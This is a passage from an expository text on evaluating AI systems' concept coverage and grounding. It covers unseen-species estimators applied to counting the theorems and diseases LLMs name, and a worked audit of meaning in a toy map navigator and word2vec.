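The measures so far compare a system with something external. In *Ontology Intrinsic Completeness*, Martin and Corby call this extrinsic completeness. They contrast it with intrinsic completeness, which is how many of the objects in a knowledge base have the relations that a stated rule requires. One of their example rules requires every class to have an informal definition and a link to at least one other class. The link must state either that one class is a subclass of the other or that the two exclude each other. Their function C% returns the percentage of objects that comply.

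Suppose a knowledge base about animals has 200 classes, of which 150 comply with the rule, and a reference work lists 2,000. Intrinsic completeness is 75%. Extrinsic completeness is 10%, if all 200 classes are in the reference work. Deleting the 50 classes that break the rule would raise the intrinsic figure to 100% (provided that no other class depended on a link to them) and lower the extrinsic one to 7.5%. The intrinsic score therefore doesn't measure coverage of the world, but an editor can use it to find exactly where a relation is missing, without a reference work. Martin and Corby also let a knowledge base satisfy a rule by stating that a relation does *not* hold, which distinguishes a relation that somebody has considered and denied from one that nobody has entered.

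### Which concepts support the rest

A missing concept matters more when other concepts depend on it. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues looked for a MinSet (a smallest set of defining words) in each of their dictionaries. They drew each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to each word it helps define.

A dictionary of five words shows the method. It defines *large* by *small*, *small* by *large*, *person* by *human*, *human* by *person*, and *giant* by *large* and *person*. No definition uses *giant*, so we can remove it. In a bigger dictionary, we would repeat this step until every remaining word helped to define another. The remaining words are called the Kernel, and here they form two loops of two words each. A reader who knows neither word in a loop can't learn them by looking them up, so she must already know one word from each loop, such as *large* and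 *person*. Any such pair is a minimal grounding set, or MinSet, so this dictionary has four MinSets.

The Kernel makes up between 8% and 12% of the words in the real dictionaries. The MinSets are far smaller, with 373 words for Cambridge, 452 for Longman, 1,094 for WordNet and 1,396 for Merriam-Webster, or between 1% and 2% of each dictionary. No known method finds a MinSet quickly in every network, and for the two larger dictionaries Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues report sets that are only close to the minimum. They also ignored grammar, word order and all but the first meaning of each word. Most of the Kernel is a single tightly connected Core, whose words are on average more frequent and learned at a younger age than those in the rest of the dictionary. Every MinSet also includes words from outside the Core, and these tend to be more concrete.

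An examiner could use a MinSet to decide which gaps to look for first. In the five-word dictionary, a system that lacks both *large* and *small* can't learn *giant* from its definition, so one unbroken loop leaves it without three of the five words. However, a score on a MinSet shouldn't replace a score on the whole list. Each dictionary has a vast number of MinSets, and a system might know every word in one but lack several in another. A system that knows a MinSet can also learn the other words in principle, but it may not have learned them. A test that asks for definitions also doesn't check the sensory grounding that Harnad requires for the words in a MinSet.

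### Weights, and questions nobody asked

An examiner can weight each item by how often people use it, instead of looking for the concepts that others depend on. Suppose a list has 100 common words, which make up 80% of what people say, and 900 rare ones, which make up the other 20%. Within each group, people use every word equally often. System A has all the common words and 300 of the rare ones, while System B has 50 common words and 750 rare ones. System B has 80% of the words on the list and System A has only 40%, but when the words are weighted by use, System A covers about 87% and System B about 57%.

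| System | Common words | Rare words | Unweighted coverage | Coverage weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 300 of 900 | 40% | 86.7% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 750 of 900 | 80% | 56.7% |

B covers twice as much of the list, but A will recognise many more of the words it meets. Neither figure is right for every purpose. Frequency is a sensible weight for a system that follows conversation, but a hospital may care more about a rare, deadly allergy than about the common cold. Frequencies also differ between sources, such as film subtitles and medical records. The published standard should therefore include the weights.

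A benchmark also weights subjects, by how many questions it asks about each. If 40 of its 500 questions concern chemistry, chemistry counts for 8% of the score, and a subject with no questions counts for nothing. If the examiner drew the 500 questions at random from a stated list and the model answers 90% correctly, she can infer that it would answer between about 87% and 93% of the whole list correctly. If she wrote the questions herself, the 90% applies only to those questions and others like them. The model might know thousands of things she never thought to ask about, or know nothing about a whole field she forgot.

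### Estimating what a model has not said yet

One way around this is to let the model name the items. The examiner repeatedly asks for theorems, birds or diseases and tallies the names. Any finite run will miss some, but the examiner can use the repeated names to estimate how many.

Take an invented run of 1,000 answers, one item per answer, which name 400 distinct items between them.

| Times an item came up | Number of items | Answers used |
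|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 9 | 60 | 540 |
| Total | 400 | 1,000 |

The examiner can estimate the chance that the model's next answer will be new from the share of her 1,000 answers whose items occur only once, which is 250/1,000, or 25%. To see why, suppose the model has already given the next answer, so that there are 1,001. The last answer is new exactly when its item occurs only once among the 1,001. If the answers are independent draws from the same source, their order makes no difference, and the last is as likely as any other to be one of these singletons. The chance that it is new therefore equals the expected share of singletons among 1,001 answers. *Forking* (2026) sets out this exact identity. The examiner has only 1,000 answers, but one more would hardly change the share.

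This is the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed its theory while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Turing let Good publish it, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. Statisticians call the remaining 75% the *sample coverage*. It means that about 75% of the model's next answers will repeat an item already on the tally, not that the model has named 75% of its items. In effect, it is a coverage score that weights each item by how often the model gives it, so a frequent answer counts for far more than a rare one.

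Dividing the 400 items found by 0.75 gives a total of about 533, which would be right if every item were equally likely to come up, but the tally shows that they are not. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts from this conversion to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one question can have, then looks for ways to correct its shortcomings. Another standard formula, Chao 1, estimates the number of missing items as the square of the singletons divided by twice the doubletons. Here that is 250²/(2 × 60), or about 521, which brings the total to about 921. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested many such formulas and found that those based on singletons tend to underestimate the total when some items are much rarer than others.

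They also warn that classification errors can distort the result. Suppose 50 of the 250 singletons are misspellings of items that came up nine times. After the examiner merges them, she has 350 items, including 200 singletons, and the Chao 1 total falls from 921 to 683.

### How many new items another run would bring

A more modest question is how many new items the examiner would find if she collected another 1,000 answers. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes this number, which is how much we *will* discover, from the total, which is how much we *could* discover.

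Suppose an item comes up λ times per 1,000 answers on average. On the usual model for rare random events, the Poisson distribution, the derivation has four steps:

1. The chance that the item is missing from the first run is e^(−λ).
2. The chance that it appears in the second run is 1 − e^(−λ), which equals λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the second run brings it in as new: e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2 + e^(−λ)λ³/6 − … These terms are the chances of an item coming up exactly once, exactly twice and exactly three times in the first run.
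4. Adding this up over all items gives the expected number of new ones: the expected number of singletons, minus doubletons, plus items that came up three times, and so on.

The examiner doesn't need to know any item's λ, because she can use the numbers she observed. In the invented run, the estimate is 250 − 60 + 30 + 60 = 280. The last 60 has a plus sign because nine is odd. This is the Good–Toulmin estimate, published in 1956. Since 400 + 280 is already 680, the earlier total of 533 must be too low.

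The method grew out of a question that the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher. Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, show that the alternating sum for his table is 75.

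If the second run is *t* times as long as the first, we multiply the number of singletons by *t*, the doubletons by *t*², the next count by *t*³ and so on. For another 500 answers, *t* is ½ and the estimate is about 114 new items. For another 2,000, *t* is 2 and the estimate is 500 − 240 + 240 + 30,720 = 31,220, which is impossible because 2,000 answers can't contain 31,220 items. Nearly all of this comes from the 60 items that came up nine times, whose weight is now 2⁹, or 512. The formula is still right on average, but once *t* is above 1, small chance differences in the counts of common items can dominate the estimate.

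Orlitsky and colleagues average the sum over many random cut-off points, because a fixed cut-off fails for some distributions, where the last remaining term dominates. Sums that stop after a plus term tend to be too high and those that stop after a minus term too low, so the errors largely cancel. In practice, this shrinks the weights on frequent items. With two of their recommended settings, the estimate for another 2,000 answers is 377 or 379.

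They also proved that no method that works for every possible distribution can reliably predict the number of new items in more than roughly log *n* times as many answers as the *n* already collected. Eriksson describes how to predict further by assuming that the frequencies of rare items follow a power law. For the invented run, this gives 395 new items in another 2,000 answers, close to the smoothed figures, and about 6,760 in another 100,000. The smoothed estimate for the same 100,000 is about 1,160, 1,900 or 3,720, depending on whether the examiner bases it on items that came up at most 6, 8 or 10 times. She can't tell from the run which of these estimates is right.

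### How many theorems do LLMs know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities: How Many Theorems Do LLMs Know?*, applied these methods to nine LLMs, all since superseded. In their procedure, KnowSum, the examiner gives the model the same prompt many times, discards invalid answers, merges different names for the same thing, counts how often each item came up, and estimates how many more distinct items would appear in a longer run.

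Each model received 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each and 3,000 requests for 50 human diseases each. A theorem counted as valid if its name matched a page in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and two names counted as one theorem if they led to the same page. In the stricter of two tallies, the name also had to include the word *theorem*. For diseases, a program looked for a near match to each answer among the names and synonyms in the Disease Ontology, then merged answers that matched the same identifier.

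The final estimate covers a run 100 times as long as the actual one. The *seen knowledge ratio* is the number of items that came up divided by the estimated total, which is that number plus the number of items still expected to come up.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
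| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

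GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method detects knowledge an ordinary count misses, since they would expect the newer model to know more.

The seen knowledge ratio doesn't measure coverage, though the two are easily confused. Qwen2.5 has a perfect ratio for diseases because the formula predicts no further diseases from it, yet its 763 diseases are only 6% of the Disease Ontology. Llama 3 70B has the lowest ratio for diseases in the table but by far the widest coverage, with 15% of the ontology seen and 64% estimated. Measuring coverage still requires dividing by the size of an outside list, such as the ontology.

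### Can the estimates bear this much weight?

Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data. They used a half, a third or a quarter of the replies to estimate how many new items the rest contained, and the estimates were close to the actual numbers. These tests extrapolate to at most three times the observed data, whereas the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. For 600,000 requested names, the natural logarithm of *n* is about 13. Schmitz and Rahmann found some estimators accurate for samples up to ten times the size of the original, but even those require the size of the whole population.

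Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues also ran a broader count for mathematics, which accepted lemmas, laws and other named results as well as theorems, and a narrower one for diseases, which accepted only those that affect a particular part of the body. A narrow category can't contain more items than the broad one that includes it, but the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems and only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, and those for Gemini 1.5 Flash are 515 and 478. The estimates for Mistral are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts and 1,276 diseases altogether. With errors this large, the gap of 125 theorems between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo is weak evidence of a real difference.

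Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates level off at around 80. The formula levels off whatever the data, because once the examiner has fixed how many of the counts the formula uses, each weight approaches a constant as the imagined run gets longer. The leveling off therefore doesn't show that the models were running out of theorems.

The other assumption is that the answers are independent draws. Separate replies to the same prompt are close to independent because the model starts afresh each time, but names within one reply are not. A model that has just written *Pythagorean theorem* will probably not write it again, and after naming one obscure theorem from topology it may list several more. The 600,000 names are therefore 30,000 draws of 20 names each.

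Eriksson compares such data to packs of trading cards, where the packs are independent of one another but the cards inside a pack are not. He shows that the Good–Toulmin estimate still works well for a further run no longer than the first, provided pack size is limited. Grouping makes the estimate noisier but not biased, since a single unusual reply can add 20 singletons at once. He also derives valid error margins for packs of one item, but the problem is still open for larger packs. The held-out tests by Li and colleagues preserve the grouping because they hide whole replies, so they offer some reassurance about short-range estimates.

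The more damaging problem is that all the draws come from one prompt. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised the estimated total, even though the model's weights stayed the same. An examiner can test for this by running a second prompt, such as one asking only for theorems in number theory. If it quickly produces many more new theorems than the first estimate allowed for, that estimate covered only what the first prompt tends to elicit.

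This probably explains the oddest rows in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is listed as knowing about 201 theorems and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as knowing 1,331, more likely because Claude gave nearly the same list each time than because it knew fewer theorems. The tally misses any theorem that Claude would never list unprompted, even if it could state and prove that theorem when asked. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes a related point about AI systems that search for new results. The Good–Turing estimate describes what the current generator could produce but left out of one batch, not the valid results that nobody has yet found. A low chance of a new answer may mean only that the generator is repeating itself.

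The estimate can also overstate what a model knows. The check on theorems confirms only that a name exists, and a model may know the name *Sylvester–Gallai theorem* without being able to state the theorem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. To find out which theorems a model can state, an examiner has to ask about each one by name. Asking follow-up questions about the names a model has just produced will reach items that a fixed prompt never does, but the answers then depend on one another and the simple formulas no longer apply.

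## Scoring meanings against a declared standard

A coverage score treats each concept as usable or not. Quigley and Maynard propose an audit that starts from the symbols a system already has and measures how far the meaning of each one lies from a declared target, a result they call a grounding profile. Their October 2026 version audits a set of word vectors and a small network that finds places on a map. The network has a vocabulary of only six words, so a reader can check most of its figures with a calculator.

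### What the auditor declares

The navigator reads a command such as RED NORTH and outputs a position on a flat map, ten units by ten. RED names a landmark at (8, 8) and BLUE one at (2, 2). NORTH, SOUTH, EAST and WEST each name a step of one unit, so RED NORTH means the point (8, 9). The network learned by trial and error, with a reward for getting close to the right point and a bonus for ending within 0.5 units of it. Quigley and Maynard trained it on the six single words and six of the eight two-word commands, withholding BLUE EAST and RED WEST.

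Before measuring anything, the auditor makes seven declarations:

- The context in which the system uses the symbols, which here is finding places on the map.
- The type of meaning. It can be extensional (what a word picks out in the world), inferential (what follows from a statement that uses it) or social-normative (what it commits a speaker to). The navigator's meanings are extensional.
- The target, which gives each symbol its correct meaning. The target for WEST is one unit to the left, or (−1, 0).
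- The distance between two meanings. On the map this is the straight-line distance.
- The test items and their weights. The navigator's are the six words and the eight commands, all weighted equally.
- The disturbances that ought to leave a meaning alone, and how large they may be.
- The tolerances, which set how much error is acceptable. A command succeeds if the output lies within 0.5 units of its target.

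Each choice an auditor declares in her standard can change the score. *Marriage* names a legal status, supports inferences about who has which rights, and carries obligations, so she has to say which of these she is scoring. She can't score *tall* until she says whether it describes jockeys or basketball players. Irony can change what a sentence means, so she needs a new target meaning for an ironic version, but she can keep the old one for a misspelled version.

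Researchers often measure the distance between two vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, but this can make a detour shorter than the direct route. Two vectors at right angles are a distance of 1 apart, while going through a third vector halfway between them gives 0.293 + 0.293, or 0.586. Any result that relies on adding up errors therefore fails for this measure. The angle itself avoids the problem, since the two 45° steps add up to 90°.

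| Clause | Question | Result for the navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the mechanisms belong to the system, and how did it acquire them? | All learned in its own training |
| Preservation | How accurate are single words? | Largest error 0.098 |
| Correlational faithfulness | How accurate are combinations? | Largest error 0.580 |
| Etiological faithfulness | Does a mechanism contribute to success, and did training keep it for that reason? | Causal effect 0.875, history unresolved |
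| Robustness | How far can a disturbance move a meaning? | 0.840 at worst, 0.095 on average in a sample |
| Compositionality | Does the system combine its own meanings by the declared rule, and does it get new combinations right? | Largest deviation 0.062 on trained pairs and 0.670 on withheld ones, with one of two withheld commands right |

### Whose meanings, and how accurate

Authenticity is recorded rather than calculated. The record applies the separation of agent and auditor to each part that helps produce an answer. A part gets the weak grade if it belongs to the system, and the strong grade if the system also acquired it through its own learning or evolution. A dictionary that a programmer wrote and installed gets only the weak grade. A network that learned by imitating another model can get the strong grade because its own training set its weights, but the record should identify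 the other model.

The navigator has three parts. The first turns each word into numbers, the second processes the words in order and updates an internal state of 64 numbers, and the third, the readout, converts that state into two coordinates. The navigator learned all three, so it gets the strong grade. Because the readout is part of the navigator, the position it outputs is the navigator's realized meaning for the command.

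Preservation concerns single words, which Quigley and Maynard call atoms. The error for a symbol σ is *ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))*, where *g(σ)* is the realized meaning, *I(σ)* the target and *d* the declared distance. For RED, the navigator outputs (8.034, 7.955) instead of (8, 8), an error of 0.056. The largest error is 0.098, for WEST, so every word is well within the success radius of 0.5.

Correlational faithfulness applies the same formula to combinations. The navigator's error is below 0.08 on every command it practised, 0.318 on BLUE EAST and 0.580 on RED WEST. The error on RED WEST is large enough that the command fails, while the other seven commands succeed. An auditor who reported the average error, or the largest error after excluding the worst eighth of the items, would hide this failure. She should choose between the maximum and a less strict measure before she sees the results,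 based on how much harm one large error would do.

### Why RED WEST failed

An error on RED WEST could come from a poor grasp of RED, a poor grasp of WEST or a poor way of combining them. The compositionality clause separates these by comparing the system's output for a combination with what the declared rule gives when it is applied to the system's own meanings for the parts:

*δ = d(g(combination), rule(g(part 1), g(part 2)))*

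The target does not appear in this formula. On the map the rule is addition.

| Point | Coordinates | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target for RED WEST | (7, 8) | 0 |
| The navigator's RED plus its WEST | (6.957, 7.893) | 0.115 |
| The navigator's output for RED WEST | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 |

If the navigator had added its own slightly inaccurate meanings for RED and WEST, it would have landed 0.115 units from the target, well inside the success radius. Adding meanings would have worked for every command, because no single word is off by more than 0.098 and the sum of two can therefore be off by at most 0.196. The navigator's actual output for RED WEST was 0.670 units from the sum of its own meanings for the two words. It went only about half a unit west of its own RED and drifted 0.3 units north.

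On the six trained pairs, the deviation from addition never exceeds 0.062. One would expect this if the network had memorized the six results instead of learning the rule that generates them. Quigley and Maynard treat memorization as a hypothesis to test, since a network can deviate from addition for other reasons. They suggest training on more combinations or building addition into the network, but did not try either.

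The clause also has a systematicity score, the share of withheld combinations that fall within tolerance. One of the two does, so the score is 0.50. With two items, the only possible scores are 0, 0.50 and 1, and the result depends heavily on the tolerance. All eight commands would pass with a radius of 0.6, while both withheld ones would fail with a radius of 0.1.

Quigley and Maynard also trained the same network by showing it the correct coordinates directly. Its errors on the two withheld commands were 0.458 and 0.337, so both commands succeed and its systematicity is 1. It still hadn't learned to add, since its deviations on those commands were 0.458 and 0.334, compared with at most 0.057 on trained pairs. Its higher score also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.4, each network would pass one withheld command. At 0.33, the first would pass one and the second none.

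A system can also combine its meanings perfectly and still be wrong. If a navigator placed RED at (5, 5) and added every direction correctly, its deviation would be zero, but it would miss every RED target by more than four units. A large deviation can also come from the auditor's rule rather than the system. In ordinary English, a rule that builds *red herring* from *red* and *herring* gives a coloured fish rather than a misleading clue, so an auditor who finds a large deviation there should change her rule. She shouldn't change it just to fit the outputs she is scoring, because the deviation would then be small whatever the system did.

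### Switching a mechanism off

A system can give right answers for a reason that has nothing to do with the mechanism an auditor wants to credit. Etiological faithfulness (from the Greek for *cause*) therefore concerns one named mechanism, *M*, and has two requirements. *M* must contribute to success now, and it must have survived training because it contributed. The auditor measures the present contribution by switching *M* off:

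*ACE(M) = average of [Pr(success with M on) − Pr(success with M off)]*

ACE stands for average causal effect. In the navigator, *M* is the processing of every word after the first. With *M* switched off, the output for RED NORTH is the navigator's position for RED, which is more than a unit from the target. Successful commands fall from seven of eight to none, so the effect is 7/8, or 0.875. Quigley and Maynard had declared that an effect of at least 0.10 would count, so the mechanism passes.

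Researchers call this kind of intervention ablation. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it as often the first step in understanding a network, because it is simple. It tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, but it is cruder than replacing the information that the component carries. In the navigator, for example, switching off the second word removes both the direction and whatever else the network does at that step. Quigley and Maynard tried another ablation, in which the step still runs but receives zeros in place of the direction. The effect was again 0.875, and they still could not separate the direction from other processing that the zeros disturb.

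The result also depends on what counts as success. An earlier version of the paper audited a less accurate navigator, which missed the target for RED NORTH by 0.590. The direction mechanism moved the navigator's output about 1.3 units north, but the command failed whether the mechanism was on or off, so the causal effect was zero. A measure based on distance would have shown the mechanism's contribution. In the newer audit, switching the mechanism off increases the average distance from the target by 0.853 units.

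Shortcuts, such as fetching whichever mug is nearest, can inflate the effect. The formula therefore lets the auditor average over situations in which she has broken the link between the misleading cue and success, provided she names the cue in advance. Quigley and Maynard did not name one for the navigator, so its 0.875 comes from the ordinary commands.

They do propose an experiment that would use this feature. Researchers would choose two systems that are equally accurate on images and text, one that learned to match pictures with captions and one that learned by acting in an environment. Both would then attempt the same physical task, with and without cues that happen to accompany the captions. They predict that the system that learned by acting will depend less on those cues. If so, the two systems would have the same accuracy score but different causal scores. Nobody has yet reported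 running the experiment.

### Why training kept the mechanism

A firm may hire someone to do its accounting and later discover that only she can fix the printer. If she stays home and the printing stops, the firm learns that it depends on her, but not why it hired her or has kept her on.

An ablation gives the same limited kind of evidence. The navigator's training rewarded it both for getting closer to the target and for ending inside the 0.5-unit radius, but the audit defines success by the radius alone. Training may have kept the direction mechanism because it brought the output closer, with success inside the radius as a by-product. Ablations can't distinguish this from training having kept the mechanism for that success, because the trained network behaves the same way in both cases. An ablation can also show no effect even though training kept the mechanism because it contributed to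 success, if another part of the network takes over when the mechanism is removed.

To investigate the mechanism's training history, a researcher has to change the training. Quigley and Maynard suggest retraining the navigator with a reward that depends only on the landmark, not the direction. If the mechanism no longer developed, that would be evidence that rewards for following directions had produced it. Separating the effect of the bonus from that of the reward for closeness would take another comparison. They ran neither experiment, so the audit marks the mechanism's history as *uncertified*, which means only that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The other possible marks are *certified* and *failed*.

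Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback connects a chatbot's internal states to the world by selecting those that track facts. To support this claim for a particular mechanism, the audit would need evidence that feedback on factual accuracy, and not on politeness or confidence, helped to keep it. Better answers after training on feedback are not enough. It is also unclear whether ordinary training selects anything in the first place. Natural selection keeps some existing variants and discards others, whereas the usual training methods calculate a small change to every weight, so an auditor who calls this selection has to say what the variants are.

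### How far a disturbance can move a meaning

To score robustness, the auditor finds, for each item, the disturbance within the permitted size that changes the item's meaning most. She then reports an upper limit on this change that holds for a declared share of the items, such as 90%.

Quigley and Maynard disturbed the navigator's internal state, a list of 64 numbers, by adding any vector of length up to 0.5. The readout is linear, so a given push moves the output by the same amount wherever the state started. The readout multiplies a push in the most sensitive direction by 1.680, so the output can move at most 1.680 × 0.5 = 0.840 units on the map. This is larger than the success radius, so a push in that direction could make even a perfectly accurate command fail.

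Pushes of the same length in 256 random directions moved the output by only 0.095 units on average. They had less effect because the output has just two coordinates, so most of the 64 directions don't affect it, and a random push lies mostly along those. An auditor who tested only with random noise would conclude that the navigator was about nine times steadier than it is in the worst case.

Which figure matters depends on what is likely to disturb the system. Random noise in the circuits would rarely do harm, but someone looking for a weakness would find the sensitive direction. The 0.840 is also proportional to the radius, so a radius of 0.25 would have given 0.420. The audit does not tie the radius of 0.5 to any disturbance the navigator would meet, so the 0.840 is better evidence of where the network is sensitive than of whether it is reliable. Reducing the readout's sensitivity might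 help, although Quigley and Maynard did not test this.

### A pilot where the auditor supplied the readout

The second system is word2vec, a program that learned a vector of 300 numbers for each word from Google News. Quigley and Maynard used a reduced set of 43,981 words. They chose inferential meanings and scored the vectors against two groups of human ratings, one of how related two words are (such as coffee and cup) and one of how similar they are (such as coffee and tea).

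Word2vec outputs only vectors, so the auditors had to derive answers from them. For each pair of words, they compared the rank of the vectors' similarity with the rank of the human rating. If a pair ranks above 90% of the others by human rating and above 75% by vector similarity, the error is 0.15. A word's error is the average over its pairs. The median error was below the declared tolerance of 0.20 on both collections, but the same vectors matched human ratings of relatedness (correlation 0.77) more closely than ratings of similarity (0.48).

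The auditors also supplied the method for combining words into phrases, which was to add the adjective and noun vectors and scale the sum to length one. They then replaced the adjective with a synonym, an antonym or an unrelated word, and tested whether the three new phrases ranked in that order of closeness to the original. The ranking was right for 41.0% of the phrases whose adjectives the auditors had set aside, compared with about 17% for random ordering. Opposites seem to be one source of difficulty, since replacing an adjective with its antonym moved the phrase vector slightly less, at the median, than replacing it with a synonym.

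This supports a narrower claim than the navigator's results do. The vectors come from word2vec, but the auditors combined two of them to represent each phrase. The 41.0% therefore describes the learned vectors as combined by this instrument, and is not evidence that word2vec can interpret phrases. The phrase vectors fit the addition rule perfectly because the auditors made them by addition. The score also does not show that word2vec handles new combinations. The auditors kept the adjectives out of their own adjustments, but nobody checked whether the phrases had appeared in the news articles.

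The instrument also affects measured robustness. When the auditors introduced a one-letter typo, 86.8% of the misspelled words were missing from the vocabulary, so the instrument dropped them. With three typos per phrase, 62% of the phrases lost every word and dropped out of the test. The remaining phrases changed only moderately, with a median close to the 0.24 produced by a single typo (the maximum is 1). Counting the lost phrases as completely changed raises the median to 1.0.

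To test the causal clause, the auditors shuffled the vectors so that each word received another word's vector. Agreement with people about which of two word pairs is closer fell from 78.7% to 49.5%, roughly chance, for an effect of 0.292. The auditors then removed the ten directions along which the vectors vary most. Agreement fell only to 74.3%, an effect of 0.044, which is below the threshold of 0.10. The same system therefore passes or fails the causal requirement depending on which mechanism the auditor names and how she switches it off. The system's history is also uncertified, because Word2vec was trained to predict which words occur near each other, and its agreement with human ratings may be only a by-product.

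### Undeclared bounds and familiar answers

Quigley and Maynard say that auditors should fix acceptance bounds before they look at results, but they left most of their own undeclared. They set a threshold for the navigator's causal effect but not for its largest errors, robustness, deviation from addition or systematicity, so those measurements describe the network but can't be scored as a pass or a fail. Their strongest verdict requires a pass on every clause, including the history, so neither system can receive it. They argue that a bound should depend on the consequences of error, and a toy navigator's errors have none. That is a fair reason for leaving the bounds open in a demonstration, but it means that nobody has yet seen the audit reach a verdict on a system in use.

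The tests are also very small. The navigator's results come from a single training run, and the audit tested new combinations with only two commands. More seriously, the answer key uses the same target points that the reward trained the network to reach. The network's low errors on single words and practised commands therefore show mainly that the training worked, and its agreement with the key may show only that it learned the meanings the analyst assigned. The withheld commands are better evidence because the reward never covered them, and the network did worst on those.

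The profile depends only on the declared items. If the map had ten landmarks and the navigator had words for only two of them, every number in its profile would be the same.

### What an audit of a large language model would declare

The auditor of an LLM would first have to define what counts as the system. It might be the trained weights alone, or the weights together with a search engine and the developer's standing instructions. Then she would narrow the subject, perhaps to the inferential meaning of English cookery terms. For instance, "the soup is simmering" implies that the soup is hot but not that it is boiling hard.

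Her target could be 20 such inferences for each of 300 terms, with the answers agreed by a panel of cooks. The error for a term would be the share of its 20 inferences that the model gets wrong. A limit on the maximum error would be too strict with so many terms, so she might require an error of at most 0.10 on at least 95% of them. If 279 of the 300 met that tolerance, the model would score 93% and fail. It would have passed if she had required 90%, so she needs to publish the required percentage beforehand.

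If the model answers the questions itself, the readout is part of the system being tested. If she trains a probe on its activations instead, she has supplied the readout and deserves part of the credit for the result. Neither result would show that the model's word *simmer* refers to simmering pots. To test that, she would have to declare extensional meanings and use different items, such as photographs of pans or readings from a hob, and a model that accepts only text might be unable to take the test.

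New combinations would be hard to find, because the training text is enormous and usually secret. A tester could invent some, but the correct meaning would then be uncertain. Quigley and Maynard's example is *quantum fridge*, which people could reasonably interpret in several ways. Testing whether an LLM's concepts fit together more generally requires other methods.

The causal clause would be the most difficult because an auditor would have to name a mechanism among billions of weights and a way to switch it off. Removing too much makes the model worse at everything and exaggerates the effect, while removing too little may let other parts compensate and hide it. Checking the history would require saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or permission to retrain it with different rewards. Developers of commercial models rarely offer either, and outsiders often can't check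 even what developers do publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from public documents by 12 model developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% from the information released alongside them. An outside auditor who can see only a model's answers could still score single terms, combinations and the effect of rewording a question, but she would have to leave the causal effect blank and mark the history uncertified.

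## Testing whether the concepts fit together as the world does

A model may correctly name the countries that Vienna, Budapest and Lisbon are in and still represent Vienna as closer to Lisbon than to Budapest. An audit that scores one symbol at a time can miss this error, and Quigley and Maynard's composition clause is hard to apply to an LLM. So researchers have looked for other ways to compare the structure of a whole set of concepts with the structure of the things they stand for.

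### Comparing distances

The simplest test is to compare distances. Suppose an examiner measures the distance between each pair of a model's vectors for four cities. She ranks the pairs from nearest to farthest, then compares that ranking with one based on the distances between the actual cities.

| Pair | Distance on the ground | Rank | Distance between vectors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna–Budapest | 210 km | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
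| Vienna–Prague | 250 km | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Prague–Budapest | 440 km | 3 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Prague–Lisbon | 2,240 km | 4 | 0.70 | 4 |
| Vienna–Lisbon | 2,300 km | 5 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Budapest–Lisbon | 2,470 km | 6 | 0.75 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* pairs, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here that is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

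If we swap the model's vectors for Vienna and Lisbon, the correlation falls to −0.43. So if we hold the meaning of *distance* fixed, comparing distances can expose the kind of swap that, according to the permutation argument, no true-or-false test can detect. It exposes fewer swaps when the layout is regular. If the vectors for the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, moving every month to the next one's place changes none of the distances. A mirror image of Europe would also get a perfect score.

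Abdou and colleagues applied this idea to colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the geometry of colour words in models trained only on text aligns with the geometry of human colour perception. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. Such a probe also fixes the map's orientation, but the researcher has supplied the means of reading the map from the activations.

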